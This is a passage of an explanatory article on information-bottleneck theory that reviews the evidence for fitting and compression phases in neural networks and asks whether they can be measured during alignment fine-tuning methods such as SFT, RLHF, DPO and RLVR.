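# Do fitting and compression phases occur during alignment fine-tuning, and can we measure them?

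## What are fitting and compression phases, and why look for them in alignment fine-tuning?

Some researchers believe that a neural network trains in two phases, fitting and then compression. During fitting, the network's internal activity comes to carry more information about the correct answers. During compression, that activity carries less and less information about the inputs, because the network drops details that don't affect the answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported both phases in small networks that sort inputs into two classes.

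In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for all the training that follows. Alignment fine-tuning is the post-training that shapes how the model behaves, including which instructions it follows, what it refuses, and which of two possible answers it gives. Whether fitting and compression phases occur during alignment fine-tuning is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some information theory.

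### Entropy and mutual information

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the input or the previous layer's activations, using weights that training gradually adjusts. The activations at a given layer are the network's representation of the input. Call the input X, the representation Z, and the target (the answer the network should give) Y. Fitting and compression concern how much information Z contains about Y and X, so we need a way to measure that information.

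Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify which value a random quantity took. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pair of fair coins has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because you could guess the result correctly most of the time.

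Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the number of bits of information Z gives you about X. It equals the entropy of X minus the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Z. For example, suppose X is the result of a fair coin flip and Z is a friend's report of it, which is wrong one time in ten. Before the report, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about X. Afterwards, you have 0.47 bits, because the report has a 90% chance of being right, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the friend were right half the time, and 1 bit if the friend were always wrong, because you could reverse the report.

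As that last case shows, mutual information does not change when you relabel or rearrange Z in a way that can be undone. If a network rotates its representations or halves them all, the true I(X;Z) stays the same. Also, if your friend passes the report to a second friend, the second cannot end up knowing more about the coin than the first. For the same reason, in a network where each layer computes only from the layer before, later layers can lose information about the input but cannot regain it.

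### The information bottleneck and the information plane

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to summarise a signal when only some of it matters. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave it came from, yet it keeps all the words. What counts as a good summary depends on the target, and they captured this with a single quantity to minimise:

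I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The first term penalizes every bit that Z keeps about the input, and the second subtracts β for every bit that Z keeps about the target. A larger β therefore gives more weight to keeping information about the target relative to compressing the input.

For example, let X be two fair coin flips and let Y be the first flip alone. A representation that copies both flips keeps 2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, for a total of 2 − β. Copying only the first flip gives 1 − β, and ignoring the input gives 0. Lower is better, so ignoring the input is best when β is below 1, and copying only the first flip is best when β is above 1. No value of β makes the second flip worth keeping. Tishby and colleagues point out that, in general, β = 0 maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the best representation becomes arbitrarily detailed.

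The 1999 work treated this as a coding problem. Its later use in deep learning rests on a bolder idea, which *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes as judging representations by mutual information. The best representation is then the one that shares as much information as possible with Y and as little as possible with X.

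The information plane is a chart that shows whether a network moves towards such a representation. The horizontal axis is I(X;Z), the vertical axis is I(Y;Z), and each layer has one point for each moment of training. In the coin example, a network that began by ignoring its input, learned to copy both coins and then dropped the second would start at (0, 0), climb to (2, 1) and slide left to (1, 1). The climb is a fitting phase and the slide is a compression phase. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) defines fitting as a rise in the *estimated* information about the target and compression as a fall in the *estimated* information about the input. The distinction between estimated and true information hardly matters with two coins, but it matters a great deal with real networks.

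### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a problem small enough to list in full. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. All 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely, so the input had an entropy of 12 bits. The target was a yes-or-no label from a rule that is unaffected by rotating the sphere. This symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 groups. A network could discard everything about an input except its group, which takes at most 6 bits to identify, and still predict the label as well as possible. The rule was slightly random, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

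The standard network was tiny, with seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit used the tanh activation function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would reduce the error on that batch, and makes a small step in that direction. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. Nothing in the set-up explicitly rewarded simple representations.

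To measure information in bits, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell into. Two inputs counted as identical at a layer if they put each of its units in the same bin. Because Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had all 4,096 input patterns, they could count how often each combination of bins occurred and compute both coordinates of the information plane from those counts. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and different random training samples.

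At the start, the random weights scrambled much of the label information before it reached the deeper layers. Over the first few hundred epochs, the layers' information about the label rose. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw information about the input rise in this period too. Over the remaining thousands of epochs, the layers' estimated information about the input then fell, while information about the label mostly kept rising. All 50 networks followed much the same pattern.

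Those runs used 85% of the patterns for training. With only 5%, the layers still lost information about the input, but they also lost information about the labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby likened this to overfitting, where a network learns the accidents of a small sample. They attributed much of it to the compression phase, which simplified the layers but also removed relevant information, so compression could do harm even in the founding experiment.

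Saxe and colleagues summarize the resulting theory as three claims and dispute all three. The most basic is that deep networks go through a fitting phase, then a compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby suspected that this was a general property of stochastic gradient descent, but said it needed checking on larger problems. They found similar paths with a different rule and a different network. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they examined only gradient statistics and did not estimate information.

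Another claim is that compression *causes* good generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs the network has never seen. This is plausible because a network that has discarded the incidental details of its training examples can't rely on them later. But in 2017 Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote only that "we believe" compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, and they ran no experiment that switched compression off.

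The remaining claim is that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate of how the weights should change to reduce the error. Early in training these estimates are mostly similar, and the weights move quickly towards lower error. Once the error is small, the average estimated change shrinks and the differences between batches become larger than it. In the 2017 runs this switch came at around epoch 350, about when the paths in the information plane bent. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that the weights then move randomly among settings that keep the error low, and tend towards the most disordered state that the error allows. They reason that this maximises the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known and that, because the entropy of X is fixed, I(X;Z) has to fall.

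They used the same picture to explain why depth helps. The time needed to compress by random wandering grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Six units of compression would take one layer roughly e⁶, or about 400, steps, while three layers compressing by two units each would need about 3 × e², or 22. In their runs, a network with one hidden layer still had not captured the label information well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six layers had all of it at the output within 400 epochs.

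### What a model learns from in alignment fine-tuning

In the 2017 experiment, X was a 12-digit string and Y was a one-bit label throughout. In alignment fine-tuning, both the input and the training signal vary by method.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses that somebody wrote or selected. Given a prompt, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the example response, token by token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labellers. The loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after the first epoch, but they trained for 16 epochs because longer training improved both reward model scores and human ratings.

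A reward model takes a prompt x and a response and outputs a single score r. It is trained on human judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. If w is the preferred response and l is the other, the loss is −log σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, on 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Treated as a noisy copy of a fair coin flip, such a prediction carries only about 0.11 bits per comparison, much less than the 2017 label carried, though the size of the score gap may carry somewhat more.

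Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. Given only a prompt, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β (unrelated to the bottleneck's β) times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model it started as. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The 31,000 prompts Ouyang and colleagues used in this stage had no human labels, so there was no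 Y in the sense of the 2017 experiment, only a score for each response the model wrote.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about RLHF. For any reward r, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective takes the starting model's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Let π stand for the model in training and π₀ for the fixed starting model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when you subtract one reward from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

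L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ) ]

E is the average over a fixed dataset of comparisons. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the training signal is the label for which one raters preferred. At the first step π and π₀ are the same model, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or one bit per comparison. The model's implicit reward therefore starts out predicting preferences no better than chance. Each update then raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

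Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a program that checks the response. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) introduced the method under that name. It used about 30,000 prompts with verifiable answers, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with testable constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs. The reward is 10 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, regardless of whether anyone likes the response, and training uses the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF.

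Lambert and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. Anyone can therefore compare the same model's representations before and after each kind of training.

### What a compression phase would reveal

Applying the 2017 idea to these methods takes some care. The small networks began with random weights, whereas a language model enters fine-tuning with representations already shaped by pretraining, so it may have done much of its fitting and compressing beforehand. "Compression" also refers to several different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. A model can lose information about its input, which is compression in the 2017 sense. Its representations can contract geometrically, spreading over fewer directions, but this need not lose any information, because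 reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. Its outputs can also narrow, so that it gives less varied answers to the same prompt, even though its representations may still hold every detail of the prompt.

Fitting and compression phases are worth looking for because developers have few good ways to see what fine-tuning does inside a model. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the loss falls almost steadily during pretraining while the geometry of the representations expands and contracts, so the loss curve alone misses sizeable changes. Fine-tuning also has side effects. Ouyang and colleagues saw their RLHF models get worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation until they mixed some pretraining text back in. In the smallest Tülu 3 model, the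 score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.2 after SFT to 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR, while the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Such scores can show that a model got worse at something, but not whether its representations lost the information or the model merely stopped acting on it.

A recognisable compression phase in preference training would help developers decide when to stop. Suppose the model's information about which response raters prefer levelled off after rising, just as its information about the rest of the input began to fall. That change might show when the model had stopped learning preferences and begun discarding other information, some of which developers might want to keep. They could stop training there, or at least check what was being lost before continuing.

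## Why did the first compression phase depend on the activation function and the estimator?

Saxe and colleagues reran the 2017 experiment with the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in place of tanh. ReLU, already common in practical networks, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its activations have no upper limit, so the old bins no longer covered their range. They therefore trained the network first, found the largest activation it ever produced, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. On the resulting information plane, every ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

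Tanh may have produced the original compression phase, or the new measurement may have missed compression that did occur. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought the new measurement was at fault. To judge between these explanations, we need to know the true value of I(X;Z) in such a network.

### The infinite-information problem

Most trained networks are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose the input X is a real number with unlimited decimal places, so it takes infinitely many bits to specify exactly. A unit computes h = tanh(wX) with a nonzero weight w. You can recover X exactly from h, so h contains all of those bits, and the mutual information I(X;h) is infinite.

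The formula I(X;h) = H(h) − H(h|X) gives the same answer. The entropy of a continuous quantity, unlike that of a coin flip, can be negative. Knowing X leaves no spread in h, so H(h|X) is minus infinity. Subtracting it makes the mutual information infinite, and further training does not change that.

The 2017 inputs were discrete, with only 4,096 possible patterns, so I(X;Z) is finite. For almost any choice of weights, a tanh layer maps each pattern to different activations, even if the layer has only two units. The true I(X;Z) therefore stays at 12 bits in every tanh layer throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the falls in the 2017 plots must have been estimation errors. When they repeated the estimate with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged on 12 bits.

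Computers round numbers, which can in principle remove some information, but a standard 32-bit number can take about four billion values, compared with the 30 bins used in the 2017 study. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurement at full machine precision and found that the information estimate stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It fell only in the last and smallest tanh layers, near the end of training, when activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored different values as the same number.

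This matters for fine-tuning because prompts are discrete inputs too. If every prompt in a test set produces different activations at some layer, that layer's true I(X;Z) on the test set is the entropy of the choice of prompt, which is the same before and after fine-tuning.

Researchers have to discard some precision to get a finite number that changes during training. They can round the activations into bins or pretend that the network adds random noise to them. Either way, the result depends on the bin size or the noise strength, neither of which is part of the network.

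### A worked example with one tanh unit

Saxe and colleagues isolated the effect of binning in a model with a single hidden unit. The input X follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the unit computes h = tanh(wX), and 30 equal-width bins cover the range from −1 to 1. Since X fully determines the bin, the information the bin gives about X equals the entropy of the bin.

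If a bin runs from a to b, h lands in it when X lies between tanh⁻¹(a)/w and tanh⁻¹(b)/w, so the bin's probability is the area under the bell curve between those two values. The entropy is at most log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, which occurs when all 30 bins are equally likely.

The table gives the result for four weights. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for a ReLU unit, with bins of the same width extending up to the largest activation.

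| Weight w | Inputs landing in the two end bins (tanh) | Binned entropy, tanh | Binned entropy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits | 5.11 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits | 6.80 bits |

When w is 0.1, the activations stay close to zero, and about half of them land in the two middle bins. When w is 1, they spread almost evenly across the range, and the entropy is close to its maximum. At larger w, most inputs fall where tanh is nearly flat. At w = 10, any input further than 0.17 from zero produces an activation in one of the end bins, and at w = 100 the bin indicates little more than whether X is positive or negative.

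If a training run gradually raised w from 0.1 to 100, the measured information about the input would therefore rise and then fall, much as in the 2017 plots. But the unit would never lose any information, because tanh is invertible and you could recover X exactly at every weight in the table by computing tanh⁻¹(h)/w.

The ReLU unit, by contrast, does discard information. It outputs zero for the negative half of its inputs, so −1 and −2 give the same output. Yet its binned entropy keeps rising as the weight grows, because the positive inputs spread over more bins. In this model, the estimate falls only for the unit that preserves all the information about its input.

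Real tanh networks tend to follow the path in the table. They usually start with small weights, which keep the inputs to tanh in the range where it is close to a straight line, so the whole network can compute little more than a linear function. The weights have to grow for the network to learn anything more complicated. Saxe and colleagues found that the weights did grow in the networks they trained, and that the activations in the final layers of the tanh network ended up in the top and bottom bins. Tanh is nearly flat there, so a small change in a weight barely affects the output, and gradient descent makes smaller changes. This is another explanation for why learning slows down during the compression phase.

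Whether a tanh network shows compression also depends on how the bins are spaced. Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along the unit's input, wX, which makes the corresponding output bins very narrow near −1 and 1. With these bins, the estimated mutual information in the one-unit model kept rising as the weight grew, and compression disappeared from most layers of the 2017 network.

Adding noise to make the measurement creates a related problem. If we add noise with variance 1 to a linear unit h = wX before measuring, the information is ½ log₂(1 + w²), which is 0.5 bits when w = 1 and 3.3 bits when w = 10. Raising w from 1 to 10 and making the next layer's weight ten times smaller leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the estimate rises by 2.8 bits. Reversible changes like this one don't affect true mutual information, and that was part of its appeal as a way to compare networks.

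### Other networks, other training methods

A seven-layer network with at most a dozen units per layer is unrepresentative of most deep learning, so Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on the MNIST digits, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units followed by three of 20. They replaced binning with a kernel density estimator, which treats each activation vector as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud and calculates how much the clouds overlap. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network did so only in its output layer, which used a function that is flat at both ends. These results come from a single training run of each network because the estimate required a lot of computation.

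On the 2017 task, softsign, which flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, gave modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, gave none. Compression also appeared with tanh but not with ReLU when measured with an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring activation vectors.

All of these estimates are approximate, so Saxe and colleagues looked for a case they could calculate exactly. They used linear networks, whose units only multiply and add, and trained them to imitate another linear network from noisy examples. If the inputs are Gaussian and you assume Gaussian measurement noise, the mutual information has an exact formula. The linear networks showed no compression. Since there was no estimation error, Saxe and colleagues argue that their findings don't come from a poor estimator. However, the noise was still an assumption, and they point out that no direction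 in their inputs mattered more than any other, which may not be true of real data.

They also tested whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed. Full-batch gradient descent has no such randomness, because every step uses all the training examples. Tanh networks compressed about equally under both methods, and ReLU networks compressed under neither.

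Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw that around epoch 350, the variation in gradients between batches became larger than the average gradient. This switch was real but had little to do with compression, since Saxe and colleagues also found it in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby appealed to disorder in how the weights would vary across many training runs, but I(X;Z) concerns how well you can identify an input from the activations of one network with one set of weights. Disorder in the weights gives no general reason to expect inputs to become harder to identify.

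In the experiment most relevant to fine-tuning, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were pure noise. Total information about the input showed no compression phase. Measured separately, information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones first grew and then fell. This fall happened during fitting, with no separate phase afterwards. A model could therefore drop details that don't matter for its task without a fall in total I(X;Z) or a second phase. A better way to look for discarded information in a fine-tuned model would be to measure information about particular features of the prompt separately.

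### Clustering in networks with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the infinite-information problem by building networks that include noise in their computation. After each hidden unit computes its activation, the network adds a small random number and passes the noisy value to the next layer, both during training and afterwards. Such a network can actually lose information about its input, so I(X;Z) is finite and depends on the weights.

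A little noise hardly affects what the network learns. On MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified about 50 of 10,000 validation images. Networks whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 misclassified 50 and 51, and their representations resembled those of the ordinary network. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use this kind of similarity to justify treating slightly noisy networks as a proxy for ordinary ones. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the network misclassified about 2,200 images.

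A single tanh unit can show how these networks lose information. It receives one of four inputs: −3, −1, 1 or 3. The first three have the same label and the last has a different one. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the unit carries no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the unit could carry up to 2 bits if noise never made one output look like another.

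Training puts the steep part of tanh between 1 and 3, where the label changes. As the weight grows further, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 move closer together near −1, until the noise hides their differences. The information drops each time another output joins this cluster. Once all three have merged, 0.81 bits remain, which is the amount needed to determine the label.

The compression here is real, but it still depends on the amount of noise. If the noise is strong, the three outputs with the same label overlap from the start, so no information is lost when they move closer together. The information then only rises as the outputs for the two labels separate.

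Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same thing in a noisy version of the 2017 network. In a layer with three units, information about the input rose until about epoch 28 as the activations spread out. Around epoch 80, the activations began to cluster and the information fell. Later the units saturated, which pushed the clusters into opposite corners of a cube and reduced the information further. They then retrained the network with a penalty that stopped the weights from growing freely. Most units no longer saturated, tight clusters did not form, and compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations at the start. The network reached 98% accuracy, compared with 97% without the penalty.

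These results support much of what Saxe and colleagues had argued, but they also show that saturation is only one of several causes of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a linear version of the 2017 network, which has no activation function to saturate. Its layers get narrower, so they project the inputs onto fewer dimensions, which brought some of the inputs together. The linear networks in Saxe and colleagues' main experiments had hidden layers as wide as their inputs, which may explain why they showed no compression. A two-unit network with leaky ReLU, which divides negative numbers by ten instead of setting them to zero, could also compress.

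With ordinary ReLU, the noisy 2017 network showed almost no compression. Many activations clustered at zero, but the positive ones kept spreading out, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

When activations cluster, they occupy fewer bins, so the binned entropy falls. In noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues could compare binned entropy with an accurate estimate of the mutual information, and the two rose and fell together. They concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks, including the 2017 plots, had measured clustering. Clustering is a change in the geometry of the representations and need not involve any loss of information.

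Binned entropy can miss clustering in larger networks, though. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST's images of handwritten digits and gave each unit only two bins. Almost every image still produced its own combination of bins, so the estimate stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. Yet in the later layers, the activations for images of the same digit had clearly moved closer together than those for different digits. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, so a binned estimate for a whole layer would probably stay near its maximum too.

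### The defenders' replies

While Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review for ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its review discussions, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates described above, and still found no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

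Saxe and colleagues changed their wording somewhat between versions of their paper. In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, they attributed the path through the information plane mainly to the activation function. In the 2019 journal version, they added that the theory's three claims reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information. They also wrote in the discussion section that functions like ReLU "do not always compress", which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do.

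Other researchers soon reported such cases. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, criticised the use of one set of bins for a whole ReLU network. The largest activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and between epochs, so if the bins cover the largest value overall, all the activations of some layers may fall into the lowest bin at some epochs. They instead set the bins separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted the kernel density method by scaling the assumed noise to the largest activation in the layer.

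Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 networks with each activation function on the 2017 task. Tanh networks still compressed most, but networks with several functions that don't flatten at both ends also compressed on average. The ReLU networks varied with their random starting weights. Some compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers did neither. On average across all 50, the ReLU networks' information about the input hardly changed. With a standard penalty on large weights, ReLU networks did compress late in training.

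These results refute the strong claim that compression requires an activation function that is flat at both ends. They give little support to the idea that two phases occur in a fixed order, because changing only the random starting weights could reverse the order or remove a phase.

Adaptive bins assume that a difference between activations matters only relative to the current size of the layer's activations, whereas fixed bins assume that a difference of, say, 0.05 matters equally in every layer and at every epoch. In the one-unit tanh model, bins with equal numbers of values would each hold a thirtieth of the inputs whatever the weight, so the estimate would be 4.91 bits in every row of the table and the compression seen there would disappear. Whole layers can still compress under adaptive binning, because it counts combinations of bins across units, and there may be fewer combinations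 as the units' activations become more alike. Adaptive bins seem more reasonable for a network whose next layer can rescale whatever it receives, but nothing inside a deterministic network determines which kind of bin is correct.

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) treated the dispute as a problem of statistical accuracy in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*. Their estimator sorts inputs and activations into buckets, counts how often pairs of buckets occur together, and combines the results for several bucket sizes so that their errors largely cancel. It showed compression in the kind of ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues had studied. Noshad and colleagues proved that the estimator converges quickly on the true mutual information, but the proof assumes that the dependence between the two quantities stays within a finite bound. A deterministic network with continuous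 inputs violates that assumption because its true mutual information is infinite, so we can't use the proof to decide whether the compression was real.

In 2018, Gabrié and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for entropy in large networks with certain kinds of random weights. According to the NeurIPS reviews of their paper, the formula agreed well with exact results for linear networks and indicated that compression can happen even with ReLU.

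By 2022 the defenders' account had moved closer to the critics'. In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that compression can come earlier or later in training depending on the starting weights. He also credits Goldfeld and colleagues with showing that the progressive clustering of inputs from the same class drives compression.

### The 2025 reformulation

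Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to save the theory by changing the quantity on the horizontal axis. Their version uses synergy, which is information that several inputs provide together but not separately. For example, if you flip two fair coins, seeing only one gives you no information about whether they match, but seeing both gives you the answer.

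In place of I(X;Z), they use this quantity:

(1/2N) Σ [ I(Xⁱ;Q) + I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) ]

N is the number of input features, Xⁱ is one of them, and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. Q is the network's output, reweighted to emphasise cases where the output and the correct answer occur together more often than chance would predict. If the network is always right, Q is the correct answer. The quantity is low when neither a single feature nor the set of all the others gives much information about Q.

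The new quantity is zero when the task is to report whether two coins match, because neither coin alone is informative about the answer. It is 0.5 bits when the task is to report the first coin. The ordinary mutual information between the input and the output is 1 bit for both tasks, so it doesn't distinguish them.

On the 2017 task, Westphal and colleagues compared five activation functions, including tanh and ReLU. With binned estimates, the ordinary measure showed compression only for tanh, while theirs showed it for all five. But a fall in their measure means that the correct output has come to depend more on combinations of features. The formula doesn't involve the hidden layers, so a fall can't show that a hidden layer has lost information about the input, or that the compression phase reported in 2017 was real.

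The new measure is also sensitive to the estimator. Westphal and colleagues repeated their experiments with a kernel density estimator and with a Gaussian copula estimator, which first reshapes each variable into a bell curve. Their measure still fell for all five activation functions with the kernel density estimator, but with the copula estimator it often fell and then rose again. For deep image-recognition networks, they could not interpret the paths from either estimator.

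The ordinary measure was even less stable. It showed compression only for tanh when estimated with bins, for none of the same five functions with kernel density estimation, and frequently with the copula method.

In one experiment, Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort news stories into four topics. When training started from the pretrained weights, the paths began near the middle of the information plane and varied widely from run to run. Clearer paths appeared only when the researchers first trained the model for three epochs on random labels, to remove what they describe as biases from pretraining. Even then, the copula method gave no interpretable pattern. The task was ordinary classification, not preference training, but the result suggests that a pretrained model may not follow the neat path of a small network that starts from random weights.

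### Reading the information plane as geometry

Geiger reviewed much of this conflicting evidence and tabulated twenty sets of experiments on classifiers. Six found compression, five found none, and nine had mixed results. One of the five that found no compression is a later study by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi, of idealised networks with infinitely many units per layer.

Geiger argues that many of these results do not really contradict one another, because different estimators measure different things even when the axes have the same labels. The review illustrates this with 512 data points from four equally common classes, which a network has arranged in four clusters on a plane. The estimated information about the input changes with the bin size, even though the representation stays the same. If each bin is large enough to hold a whole cluster but too small to hold two, the estimate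 is 2 bits, just enough to identify the class. With very small bins, nearly every point has its own bin, and the estimate is close to log₂ 512, or 9 bits. With very large bins, most points share one bin, and the estimate is close to zero.

Shrinking the whole representation has the same effect as enlarging the bins, so a path that moves left in the information plane may mean only that the activations have become smaller. The kernel width in a kernel density estimate, or the strength of added noise, plays the same role as bin size. Goldfeld and colleagues had focused on clustering, but Geiger counts both shrinking and clustering as geometric compression.

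On this view, the information plane is still useful if readers know how the estimator works and read the plot as showing how representations spread out or move closer together. Geiger considers the original, information-theoretic reading uncontroversial only when the true I(X;Z) is finite and the estimate is close to it, as can happen in networks that add noise or limit each unit to a few values.

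## Does compression appear when information can be counted exactly, and does it improve generalisation?

The infinite-information problem does not arise in a network whose units can take only a few values. Three units that each output 0 or 1 can form only eight patterns, so together they hold at most 3 bits. Because the same input always produces the same pattern, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), the entropy of the patterns. Calculating H(Z) doesn't require choosing a bin size or noise strength, and if it falls during training, the layer has actually lost information about its input.

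### How many samples it takes

To calculate H(Z), you need the probability of each pattern. The plug-in estimate uses observed frequencies instead. You run N inputs through the network, count how often each pattern occurs, and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. The estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits, which it reaches when every input produces a different pattern. With 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 9.97 bits, even if H(Z) is actually 50 bits.

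Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem on simulated layers whose true entropy they knew. They estimated the entropy of layers of 1 to 20 independent binary units from 1,000 samples and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. When each unit was equally likely to take either value, the true entropy rose by 1 bit per unit, up to 20 bits. The estimates began to fall short at seven or eight units and levelled off near 10 bits.

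The errors start before the ceiling because some patterns turn up more often than others by chance, and uneven frequencies have lower entropy than even ones. Eight fair units have 256 patterns, for example, so each turns up about four times on average in 1,000 samples, but the actual counts vary. For k possible patterns and N samples, the average shortfall is roughly (k − 1)/2N nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), according to a formula quoted in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014). With 1,000 samples, that is about 0.02 bits for five units and 0.18 bits for eight.

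An estimate near its ceiling can hide compression. If a layer's true entropy fell from 18 bits to 12 during training, an estimate from 1,000 inputs would stay close to 10 bits throughout.

Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 samples are enough for a layer of seven binary units, and 10,000 for a layer of ten. They base this on Wu and Yang's proof that the plug-in estimate comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error once N is at least of the order of k²/log² k. The proof doesn't specify the constant in this threshold for N, so these sample sizes are rules of thumb.

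Better estimators can handle somewhat wider layers, but they face a similar limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound on mutual information larger than the order of ln N from N samples. Even with a million prompts, the plug-in estimate for a language model could not exceed 19.9 bits.

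### Networks with rounded activations

Lorenzen and colleagues made it possible to count information exactly on the 2017 task by rounding every activation to one of 256 values. Unlike in the binning studies, the network computed with the rounded values during training, so the later layers did not receive any information lost in rounding.

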